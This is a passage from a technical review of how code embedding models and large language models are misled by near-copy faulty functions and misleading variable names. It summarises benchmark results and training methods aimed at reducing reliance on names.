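| Gemini Embedding 2 | 33.1% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 32.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Mistral Embed | 22.4% | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 21.4% | 78.4% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's large text model | 11.3% | 70.1% | 98.5% |
| BM25 | 5.8% | 23.4% | 42.2% |

Gemini Embedding 2 had the best first-place score of the 23 embedding set-ups. When its top result was wrong, that result was a faulty version of the correct function 99.4% of the time. The median difference in score between the correct function and its highest-scoring faulty version was only 0.002.

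The perfect top-ten score is weak evidence that the model recognises behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each query together with the function's name, and all five versions keep that name, so a model could find all five by name alone. Kapoor and Khan did not test the functions with neutral names, which would show how much of the top-ten success depends on the original names.

BM25 usually fails at this earlier step, because it doesn't find the group. A short description and a short function may have few exact words in common, and a name like `next_power_of_two_bitwise` matches the word "power" only if the search splits the name into parts. Even when BM25 finds the group, it has little basis for choosing the right function, since changing `<` to `<=` doesn't change any words.

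### Better than chance, but not by much

Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct version first out of five 33.1% of the time and below at least one faulty version 66.8% of the time. Random ordering would give 20% and 80%. Averaged over all 23 set-ups, a faulty version scored at least as high as the correct one 44.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The embeddings therefore contain a weak signal about behaviour.

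Eighteen of the 23 set-ups ranked the correct function first less than 20% of the time, where 20% is the rate expected from ordering the five programs at random. That baseline is questionable because it assumes the programs are interchangeable. Each faulty version is an edit of the correct function, which places the correct function in the middle of the group.

Suppose a model has no information about behaviour, and each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others. The correct function then ranks first only if all four edits lower the score, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. It ranks in the top three if at most two edits raise the score, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. OpenAI's large text model scored 11.3% and 70.1%, closer to these figures than to the 20% and 60% expected from random order. A first-place score below 20% therefore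 doesn't show that a model favours faulty code.

The two baselines agree when the pool contains only one faulty version, so that case gives the fairest comparison. Kapoor and Khan measured this by removing some of each query's faulty versions and averaging over the possible choices. The table shows how often the correct function came first. "Independent edits" is the baseline in which each edit raises or lowers the score at random.

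| Faulty versions left | Random order | Independent edits | Gemini Embedding 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67.8% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 50.7% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 33.1% | 21.4% |

Gemini Embedding 2 almost always ranks the correct program first when there are no near-copies, but adding a single faulty version lowers that rate by nearly a third. Across all 23 set-ups, the first faulty version lowered the first-place rate by between 27% and 49%. Choosing at random between the two programs would lower it by 50%, so every set-up did better than chance, though some only slightly.

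### Larger faults are no easier

The models did not consistently do better when the edit was larger. Faulty versions that differed from the correct function by one character scored at least as high as it did 43.4% of the time, and those that differed by 6 to 20 characters did so 47.5% of the time. The rate fell to 39.5% for edits of more than 20 characters, many of which removed an edge-case check, the easiest kind of fault for the models. Wrong comparisons were the hardest, at 48.0%.

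Kapoor and Khan also combined up to four faults in one function and tested four of the embedding models on the resulting functions. On the 371 tasks that allowed every number of faults from one to four, functions with one fault scored at least as high as the correct function 49.0% of the time. With four faults, the rate was 47.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The small size of the edits can therefore explain at most part of the problem. A larger edit usually moves an embedding further, but search depends on whether the embedding moves away from the query. If the embedding model doesn't connect the description with what the code computes, a function with four faults can move closer to the query as easily as a function with one.

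### What the planted choice leaves out

These figures apply only when a near-copy is in the search pool, and Kapoor and Khan put one there for every query. They don't know how often this happens in real searches. It could happen when a coding agent stores its failed attempts, when an index includes versions from before a bug was fixed, or when copies of a function have diverged. A 33.1% success rate here therefore doesn't mean that a search of an ordinary repository would return faulty code two-thirds of the time.

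The tasks are also short, self-contained Python functions written by language models. The faults are artificial, and some may not be faults under the task description. The power-of-two task specifies a positive integer, but one of its tests uses 0. Judging by the shortened code that Kapoor and Khan print, the version without the opening check works for every positive integer and fails only at 0 and below. A search that ranks this version first has still found code that does what the query asked. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that tests may go beyond the inputs a query describes, but they don't report how often this affects the labels.

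Finally, every query is in English, so the benchmark doesn't compare A with B and C directly. *pydra*, by Kitanidis and Hunter, comes closer, with about 9,000 Python examples, each with rewritten versions that behave the same and others that contain bugs. They found that leading embedding models were poor at ranking correct versions above incorrect ones, and that shared tokens and code length mattered more than what the programs did.

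Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, also compared code with code, using language models to rewrite POJ-104 programs so that they looked similar to the originals but did something else. They call these "Type IV" pairs, but the pairs are not Type 4 clones. At a cosine threshold of 0.6, the embedding model BGE-M3 wrongly accepted all but about 2 of 813 such pairs.

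This poor result is largely due to the threshold, which Li and colleagues had chosen using BigCloneBench. At that threshold the model accepted almost every pair, including about 527 of the 548 that differed in both appearance and function. Ranking the pairs by score would be a better test, because the model might still score true matches higher than look-alikes.

### Faults in code that people wrote

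Real faults are less tidy than planted ones. In *CoQuIR*, Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 23 search methods on two collections of human-written code. One has contest submissions for 348 problems in ten languages, with up to three accepted and three failed submissions per problem and language. The other has 467 bugs from open-source Java projects, each with the buggy and the fixed code. They measured how often the correct program in a pair scored higher than the faulty one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

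| Method | Contest submissions | Java bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| Voyage-code-2 | 55.6% | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's large text model | 52.2% | 62.6% |
| E5-large | 46.2% | 61.0% |
| BM25 | 46.1% | 64.9% |

Only four of the 23 methods scored above 50% on the contest submissions. The best, Voyage-code-3, was good at finding relevant programs, with an NDCG of 79 out of 100, but it ranked the correct program higher in only about six out of ten pairs.

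A score below 50% may reflect differences between the programs other than their faults. Geng and colleagues chose the accepted submissions that used the least processor time, and fast programs may differ from failed ones in style or length. Some of the failed submissions don't compile. These pairs test methods on code that people actually submit, but unlike single edits, they can't isolate the effect of correctness.

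The results for Java look better, but BM25, which only counts words, beats OpenAI's model there. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote each query by summarising the fixed code. One summary describes a method that copies a line and negates its direction. The fixed code calls `negate()`, while the buggy code calls `subtract()`. A retriever can choose correctly by matching the word "negate", without working out what either version computes. Voyage-code-3 leads BM25 by only 3.3 points, so most of its advantage over chance could come from wording.

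The published table may also contain a copying error. CodeSage-base and E5-Mistral, two unrelated models, have identical preference scores on six of the benchmark's seven datasets, and so do CodeRankEmbed and Instructor-base. Such an error wouldn't affect the five methods above, but the possibility makes the count of four out of 23 a little less certain.

Some search models accept an instruction along with the query. Geng and colleagues tested such models with an instruction to find correct code, with an instruction to find buggy code, and with no instruction. The preference scores hardly changed, so the lack of a clearer request does not explain the models' behavior.

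*Beyond Retrieval* includes failed solutions written by language models in its search pool. When both a correct and a failed solution reached the top ten for an English query, every embedding model ranked a failed one above the best correct one more than 55% of the time. The rate for Gemini Embedding 2 was 64%. Even a random order would often put a failed solution first, because about 69% of the solutions in the benchmark fail their tests. The rate is also a poor way to compare models, because a model that finds more solutions to the right problem has more chances to rank a failed one above a correct one.

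Many search systems pass their top results to a reranker, which could correct the order. A reranker is a slower model that processes the query and each candidate together, so it can compare their details. *Beyond Retrieval* tested four ready-made rerankers on English queries, and none improved the ranking. The best left NDCG almost unchanged, and the worst lowered it by about 8%. Running the candidates against tests would be more reliable, if tests are available.

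## Misleading names and large language models

An embedding model compresses a program into one vector before anyone asks a question about it. A large language model processes the question and the code together and can work through the code line by line, so it has a better chance of detecting a false name. False names still change many of its answers, but the effect depends heavily on the question.

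### Names borrowed from another program

In Face/Off, which appeared in September 2026, Shen and colleagues give each program three new sets of names. Similar names are close alternatives chosen with CodeBERT's help. Anonymous names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. Misleading names come from an unrelated donor program, matched by type and order of appearance. If the donor reads a file, function A might become:

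```python
def read_file(path):
    text = 0
    for line in path:
        if line % 2 == 0:
            text += line
    return text
```

It still adds up even numbers. Names defined outside the snippet, such as those of library functions, stay the same.

The study has four tasks: searching for code, deciding whether a description fits a function, summarising a function in one sentence, and completing a partly written function. The code search task uses embedding models. The large models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier. In the results selected here, ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary, and completion scores are the share of functions that pass their tests.

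| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Matching, accuracy | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Search, MRR | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Search, MRR | OpenAI text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
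| Summaries, ROUGE-L | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Completion, passed | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion, passed | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every case. In matching, most of the new errors came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of correct descriptions with the original names and 39% with misleading ones.

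The completion scores are harder to interpret, because Shen and colleagues removed the description of each task. With placeholders, a model has no name or description from which to infer the function's purpose, yet DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89% of the functions correctly. It may have recognised some of them, since the problems come from HumanEval, which is public. Shen and colleagues accept that such contamination could affect their results.

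### Answers that follow the donor

To see whether the models followed the false names, Shen and colleagues asked them to choose between the correct description and the donor's. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Names | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Anonymous | 81.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
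| Misleading | 52.4 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 76.1 |

Three of the models lost almost no accuracy when placeholders replaced the names, so they could identify the function from the rest of the code. With the donor's names, the same models chose the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time, though they still chose correctly about three times out of four. Placeholders are unusual names too, so unfamiliar input can't explain the difference between the two results.

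With misleading names, the summaries also resembled the donor's description more than a random one, though they resembled the correct description most.

In one completion task, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, even though the function's opening line computes a mean. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the original returns 1 and the model's version returns 0.

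Function names had the most influence on summaries, even though a function's name usually appears just once. Changing only the function's name gave an average ROUGE-L of 16.8, compared with 18.5 for changing a parameter's name and 19.0 for changing a local variable's name.

### Questions about a variable's type

Shen and colleagues found that names had little effect on type prediction when nearby code determined the variable's type. For example, a variable that starts as `[]` is a list whatever its name. In this control, which covered 317 variables from 217 Python projects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with a name that suggested the wrong type.

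Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the code determines the answer. That is probably right for questions this simple, but the control changes only one name, whereas the main tasks rename everything defined in the snippet. Results from the task of choosing between two descriptions also count against treating this as a general rule. Three models were almost always right with placeholders, so the code contained enough evidence, but false names still lowered their scores by at least 20 points. Unlike a variable's type, which can depend on a single line, a function's purpose usually depends on how several lines work together.

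### Warnings and retraining

Warning a model about false names helps somewhat. Shen and colleagues showed models examples of renamed code with correct summaries, or told them that names might have changed and asked them to substitute placeholders before answering. Several scores on misleadingly named code improved, but no prompt raised them to the level of scores on ordinary code, which changed little.

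Fine-tuning CodeT5, a smaller model, on anonymised programs improved its summaries of misleadingly named code but worsened its summaries of ordinary code. After training on ordinary programs, it scored 22.6 on ordinary code and 11.7 on misleadingly named code. Training on anonymised programs instead changed the scores to 20.9 and 15.0, nearly halving the gap. An equal mix of both kinds left the ordinary score almost unchanged at 22.7 but raised the other only to 12.3.

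Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. When Shen and colleagues shuffled every token in the code, the ROUGE-L score of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries fell from 18.8 to 15.0, about the same as for unshuffled code with placeholder names. A summary can apparently get much of its score from containing words on the right topic. If the reference summary uses words from the original names, a model that followed the logic perfectly could still lose points for using different words.

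### Losing the purpose of a class

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models on ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a set of contest solutions. The models summarised each program with and without its names, and GPT-4o rated the summaries, including its own, out of 100.

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, names removed | Contest code, original | Contest code, names removed |
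|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Removing names degraded summaries of whole classes the most. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. Removing names took less information from contest code, whose variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval.

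### Predicting what a program returns

Names should not affect a model's prediction of a program's output for a given input. *When Names Disappear* tested this on 37 complex classes and 96 complex contest programs, with four kinds of new names. The table shows the average accuracy loss across the four models in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
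|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Strings that look alike | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Words from another field, such as medicine | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The study attributes these losses largely to memorised benchmarks, where familiar names help a model recall an answer it saw in training. To test this, the researchers wrote new inputs that should produce new outputs and counted how often the models still gave the old ones. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave old outputs for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output.

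This is good evidence that some answers came from memory and that names helped to trigger them, but interrupted recall doesn't account for most of the losses. Misleading names interrupted GPT-4o's recall more than look-alike strings did, yet they lowered its accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.3%, while look-alike strings lowered it to 68.7%. A simpler explanation is that models confuse variables whose names look nearly identical, as a person would.

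The small effect of misleading names also differs from the Face/Off results, and from earlier work on search and clone detection summarised in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), where misleading names often did more harm than random ones. The instructions for predicting output required the models to simulate the program step by step. A false name distorts a model's judgement of what the program is for, but the model can simulate the program without making that judgement.

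### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Face/Off's four tasks with models released in 2026. The closest large test is *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which covers output prediction on CruxEval, a public set of short programs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on the original programs and about 76.4% after variables were renamed. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.2 on the original programs, and its score dropped less after renaming. The average drop across all models was only about 4%.

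GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76.4% after other edits that preserved the programs' meaning. If the model depended mainly on the meaning of names, renaming should have lowered its score more than the other edits did. The equal losses are more consistent with the model being familiar with the exact text of a public benchmark, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

Other recent studies use more realistic tasks. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting deliberately obscured code in readable form. The model kept wrong but plausible names from the obscured code in its version, where a reader might trust them. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Removing familiar cues, which may include more than identifiers, from the repositories lowered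 the agents' results and greatly increased the effort they needed to find the relevant code.

### Recovering the missing names

Researchers can also test what models infer without names by asking them to supply the names. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) used three standard tools to replace the names of classes, methods and fields in 51 recent Java projects with meaningless ones. Three language models then proposed replacements for the meaningless names in each method.

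DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026, did best at recovering the original names. Its answers exactly matched 9.9% of them when it was given one method, and 16.4% when it was also given the surrounding class and the methods that directly called it or that it called. Field names were the easiest to recover, with a peak of 32.9% when the model was given related code from elsewhere in the project.

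Counting only exact matches understates what the models inferred. In one example, Qwen3-30B restored the method name `isReadable` but proposed `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`. On a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, DeepSeek's best score was 34.6%.

The study also compared names by the cosine similarity of their UniXcoder embeddings. DeepSeek's best score was 81.5%, while a reimplementation of DeGuard, an older tool that recovered only 1.1% of names exactly, scored 83.0%. The averages for older tools exclude methods for which they made no prediction, but even so, a measure on which these two systems score about the same is a poor guide to whether a name is right.

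The models could infer the purpose of some code without the programmer's names, but the code still contained other words that could help. In the `isReadable` example, the method still called `canRead` on a Java `File`. DeepSeek may also have seen some of the projects in training, since its developer doesn't disclose when its training data ends.

### Asking whether two programs are equivalent

In 2025, *EquiBench* tested whether 17 language models could tell equivalent pairs of programs from non-equivalent ones, with equal numbers of each. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate, at 78.0%.

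The models scored lower when the algorithms differed than when only the variable names did. They averaged 76.4% on pairs made by renaming variables, 67.3% on pairs with different algorithms, and 67.0% on pairs with both changes. The three sets contain different programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that renaming adds little difficulty once the algorithms differ.

The models did worse on equivalent programs that looked very different. A compiler had produced equivalent versions of programs for graphics processors by reorganising loops and memory. o3-mini recognised 27.5% of these pairs as equivalent, and o1-mini only 2.5%. Both rejected more than 90% of the non-equivalent pairs, but those pairs came from unrelated programs, so a model could have rejected them for looking different.

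The opposite error also occurred. After o3-mini had correctly judged one pair of programs equivalent, the researchers made two faulty versions of the second program by deleting a different synchronisation command from each. These commands stop one part of the program from reading data before another has finished writing it. o3-mini called both faulty versions equivalent to the original, and corrected itself only after a hint about the deleted commands.

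*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* extended the test to independently written contest programs in C++, Java and Python. Its o4-mini results, cited in the discussion of controlled tests, also show roughly how large the link between similarity and false acceptance is. In a statistical model that allowed for difficulty, length and language, an increase of one unit in CodeBLEU, a measure of overlap in text and structure, raised the odds of a "yes" by 24%. True equivalence multiplied the odds by about 43. Similarity therefore biased o4-mini's answers but didn't dominate them. Overlap in wording alone had no significant link with false acceptance.

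Smaller models often had a cruder bias. Mistral 7B labeled every equivalent pair written in two different languages as equivalent, but it did the same for about 99% of the non-equivalent ones. o4-mini was much more accurate but inconsistent, giving different answers across three runs on 18% of 900 pairs.

The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Both newer models judged 19 correctly, and all three models missed 24. These results don't measure the newer models' overall accuracy, because the pairs were chosen for o4-mini's failures. Faulty labels may also explain some of the shared misses, since a manual review found labeling problems in 17 pairs.

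Recent language models seem better than embeddings at finding functions that behave alike when run. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared methods for this task. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 68% of these functions, while measures of textual overlap found 26% to 29%. Embedding-based measures also did much worse than the language model.

### Human readers

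Names can mislead programmers too, so a model that makes the same mistake isn't necessarily reading code in an unusual way. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

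| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

The two best models lost little or nothing when names were uninformative but more than ten points when names were misleading. Beginners lost about eight points in either case, which suggests that losing helpful names hurt them more than believing false ones did. Intermediate students' results were more like the models'.

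The most experienced students did best with misleading names, and Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely on structure instead of names. The evidence is thin, because the percentages fit 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students treated as experts were also undergraduates who had rated their own experience.

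The researchers expected misleading names to make the models more confident in their wrong answers, but found no consistent effect. Confidence rose on 24 of 50 tasks and fell on 26. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the largest current models differ from people.

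## Training methods meant to reduce dependence on names

In the four-way test, a model that follows names scores the pair A and B too low and the pair A and C too high. Training can correct either error. With the test's invented scores, raising the score for A and B from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the function effect from 0.175 to 0.275 and reduces the name effect from 0.375 to 0.275. Lowering the score for A and C from 0.90 to 0.70 changes both effects by the same amounts. But the two corrections need different training pairs, and most methods supply only pairs like A and B.

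### Pairing a program with its own rewrites

ContraCode, the method introduced in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, makes its matching pairs automatically. Its creators started with 1.8 million JavaScript methods from GitHub:

1. A compiler tool rewrites each method with a mixture of 11 kinds of edit. Some rename variables or replace names with random tokens, some remove code that has no effect or calculate constants in advance, and some change the layout.
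2. The tool decides at random which edits to apply each time, and produces up to 20 versions of a method.
3. Two versions of the same method form a matching pair. Versions of other methods serve as wrong answers, and the system stores the embeddings of more than 100,000 of them for comparison.
4. The model trains on these examples with the InfoNCE loss.

The names often differ between the two versions, so the model can't rely on matching names to find the right answer. This addresses some of the pairs that do the same thing but use different names. The tool could turn `total` into `q`, but it wouldn't replace A's loop with B's call to `sum`, so the matching versions keep the same algorithm. The wrong answers are unrelated methods, so training includes almost nothing like C. One of the 11 edits may even make C harder to reject, because it drops random lines, which can change what a program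 does, and the model must still treat the result as a match.

The test used 274 programs that people had written to solve 33 HackerRank problems. Programs were compared by cosine similarity, with no further training of the model. One program in each pair was then rewritten. The compiler tool generated 4 or 16 versions of it, and the version that hurt the model's performance most was kept. The table gives AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

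| Method | Original programs | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text (edit distance) | 69.6 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| Network with random weights | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Predicting hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| ContraCode and hidden tokens | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

ContraCode is far more robust to rewriting than the other models, but the rewrites used to test it came from the same tool that produced its training data. On programs that different people wrote independently, it beat a network with random weights by only 3.4 points. It had learned to recognise a program after certain edits, which is much easier than recognising that two separately written programs do the same thing.

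The last row shows that adding the hidden-token task gave the best score on ordinary programs but removed most of the robustness. Names help a lot in predicting hidden tokens, so the extra task probably made the model depend on them again.

Renaming also helped less than the other edits on a different task, predicting variable types. Leaving it out of pre-training lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 51.9%, while leaving out the edits that simplify code lowered it to 50.7%. The paper notes that renaming removes useful information. When a model was trained from scratch to predict method names, adding edits that included renaming lowered its F1 from 16.9 to 15.7.

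*TransformCode* (2023) goes further by normalising every variable name before contrastive training. The model then can't be misled by variable names, but it also loses any useful information they carry.

### Edits designed by a language model

ContraCode's creators had to choose and program their edits by hand. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, gave both jobs to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed it five Python programs and a list of existing edits, and asked for a new edit that would preserve the behaviour of all five. After collecting 20 ideas, they had the model write 20 implementations of each and kept the best. They scored an implementation T on 1,000 sample programs with

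$$R(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A\big(x_i,T(x_i)\big)\,L\big(x_i,T(x_i)\big)$$

Here A is 1 if the rewritten program passes the original's tests and 0 if it fails. L is the distance a clone detector assigns to the two versions, from 0 (clone) to 1 (non-clone). An edit scores well if it often preserves tested behaviour and still leads the detector to miss the clone. The whole process took 420 requests to the language model, at an estimated cost of less than $50, and the finished edits run without one.

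The researchers then searched for harmful combinations of edits. In each of ten rounds they applied every available edit to the five most harmful versions so far, and discarded any result that failed its tests. They had trained the four detectors on contest solutions, using separate problems for training and testing. These are the average distances between a program and its most harmful rewrite, so 0 is ideal:

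| Detector | Four familiar edits, written by hand | Same four, written by Gemini | Gemini's 20 new edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.929 |

The four familiar edits rename variables, rewrite conditions, exchange `for` and `while` loops, and reverse `if` statements. Even the worst combinations of the hand-written versions did fairly little damage. Most of the damage came from the new edits, such as "Modular State Threading with Generator Chaining", which seem closer to deliberate obfuscation than to ordinary rewriting. Names therefore can't have been these detectors' main weakness. After Hejlek and colleagues fine-tuned UniXcoder, its scores on contest programs also hardly depended on names.

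Hooda and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT on programs edited in only the four familiar ways. Training on the hand-written versions of these edits mainly protected the detector against those same versions. Training on Gemini's versions protected it against both sets, but helped only slightly against the 20 new edits. The evidence that retraining produces robust detectors is therefore limited to the kinds of edit used in training. A detector can learn to ignore renaming in this way without getting much better at recognising function.

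### Learning to restore names

Another approach is to obfuscate the names in source code and train a model to recover them, as Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021) did in *DOBF*. Given a version of A with names such as `FUNC_0` and `VAR_1`, the model would have to produce `add_evens` and `total`.

This is harder than CodeBERT's hidden-token task, because the model can't copy the name from elsewhere in the function and has to infer it from the remaining code. If programmers name functions accurately, the 0 in `n % 2 == 0` is the only evidence that the missing name is `add_evens` and not `add_odds`. The task therefore rewards the model for using the character that differs between A and C.

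The method is most relevant to pairs that share a function but not names, because it trains the model to work without names. However, it never compares two programs, and it doesn't teach the model to reject a false name, since the names in the training answers are the ones programmers chose. C would still have `add_evens` in its first line. Roziere and colleagues reported relative improvements over existing approaches of up to 5.3% in code search and 12.2% in translation between programming languages without paired examples.

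*ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to newer models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters. DOBF trains the model only on the list of recovered names, while ObscuraCoder also trains it on the code itself and on translating in both directions between original and obfuscated versions. The training data included about 55 million such pairs in seven programming languages. The obfuscator hid a varying share of the names, up to 90%, so that some names always remained as clues. In about a quarter of the samples, it also hid the names of imported libraries, which breaks the code but makes the model infer a library from how the program uses it.

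Paul and colleagues report consistent gains over both ordinary next-token training and a version of DOBF in tests of code understanding and code generation. But these models generate code, so the gains don't show how names would affect the cosine similarity between embeddings.

### Fine-tuning search models on renamed code

The most direct remedy for a search model is to fine-tune it on code with the names replaced. *CLARC* does this with two of the models from its renaming tests, using 5,472 pairs of English descriptions and C or C++ functions from separate repositories. It trains each model for five passes over the pairs with the InfoNCE loss. The training code has three versions, one with its ordinary names, one with neutral names and one with random names. The table gives MRR, multiplied by 100.

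| Model and test group | Fine-tuned on | Tested with ordinary names | Tested with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, Group 1 | Nothing | 58.84 | 29.52 |
| | Ordinary names | 76.51 | 50.71 |
| | Random names | 75.89 | 60.93 |
| CodeT5+, Group 2 | Nothing | 46.67 | 11.27 |
| | Ordinary names | 67.00 | 23.80 |
| | Random names | 59.98 | 32.03 |
| OASIS, Group 1 | Nothing | 86.54 | 78.74 |
| | Ordinary names | 84.98 | 72.26 |
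| | Random names | 82.80 | 77.18 |
| OASIS, Group 2 | Nothing | 88.30 | 60.19 |
| | Ordinary names | 78.26 | 45.59 |
| | Random names | 68.18 | 45.38 |

Training on random names raised CodeT5+'s score on randomly named functions in Group 1 from 29.52 to 60.93. About two-thirds of that gain also appeared after training on ordinary names, so most of it came from learning the task. The remaining gain, about 10 points, came from the random names themselves. Training on them barely lowered the score on ordinary code, which was 75.89 instead of 76.51.

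*CLARC* concludes that fine-tuning is insufficient because a gap between ordinary and renamed code remains. With random names a gap did remain, although in Group 1 it fell by half, from 29 points to 15. With neutral names it nearly disappeared. After training on neutral names, CodeT5+ scored 74.49 on ordinary Group 1 code and 72.69 on neutrally named code. The same model scored only 52.34 with random names, little better than after ordinary training, so the training helped with placeholders such as `func_a` but not with unfamiliar names in general.

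OASIS started as a much stronger model, and fine-tuning mostly made it worse. Its score on randomly named functions in Group 2 fell from 60.19 to 45.38 after training on random names. Training on ordinary or neutral names lowered the score to about the same level, so the random names can't be the cause.

The creators' explanation is that OASIS had already adapted well to C and C++, whereas CodeT5+ still had a lot to learn. The kind of training may matter too. OASIS had been trained with hard negatives and graded similarity labels, which teach fine distinctions, and repeated training with mostly unrelated functions as wrong answers could have overwritten some of that learning. All these results come from one training recipe, so fewer passes or harder wrong answers might work better.

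Training a model not to rely on names lowers its scores most where names hold information that the code lacks. In Group 2, where functions use types defined elsewhere, CodeT5+ scored 7 points lower on ordinary code when trained on random names instead of ordinary ones, and OASIS scored 10 points lower. The clone detectors that Yu and colleagues trained on abstract names lost very little when tested on ordinary code, but their task was closer to recognising topics.

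### Training on programs that only look alike

None of these methods trains the model to separate A from C. Li and colleagues trained embedding models on such pairs, using the rewritten POJ-104 programs from their look-alike test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo produced four kinds of variant from each original program, with the same or a different function and similar or dissimilar text.

A variant labelled as matching the original's function had to pass the tests for the original's problem, while a non-matching one had to run successfully and give a different output. The non-matching labels should be more reliable, since tests can prove that two programs differ but not that they are equivalent. A variant's CodeBLEU score, which measures overlap in text and structure, determined whether it counted as looking similar to the original. Two reviewers checked a fifth of the accepted programs.

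The four kinds resemble the four-way test, but they vary the whole text and not just the names. A look-alike may share names with the original, or layout, or a general structure. These are the percentages of pairs that BGE-M3 classified correctly at a cosine threshold of 0.6:

| Kind of pair | Before training | Trained on POJ-104 | Trained on the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, similar text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
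| Same function, different text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Different function, different text | 3.8 | 29.6 | 84.5 |
| Different function, similar text | 0.2 | 14.9 | 74.3 |

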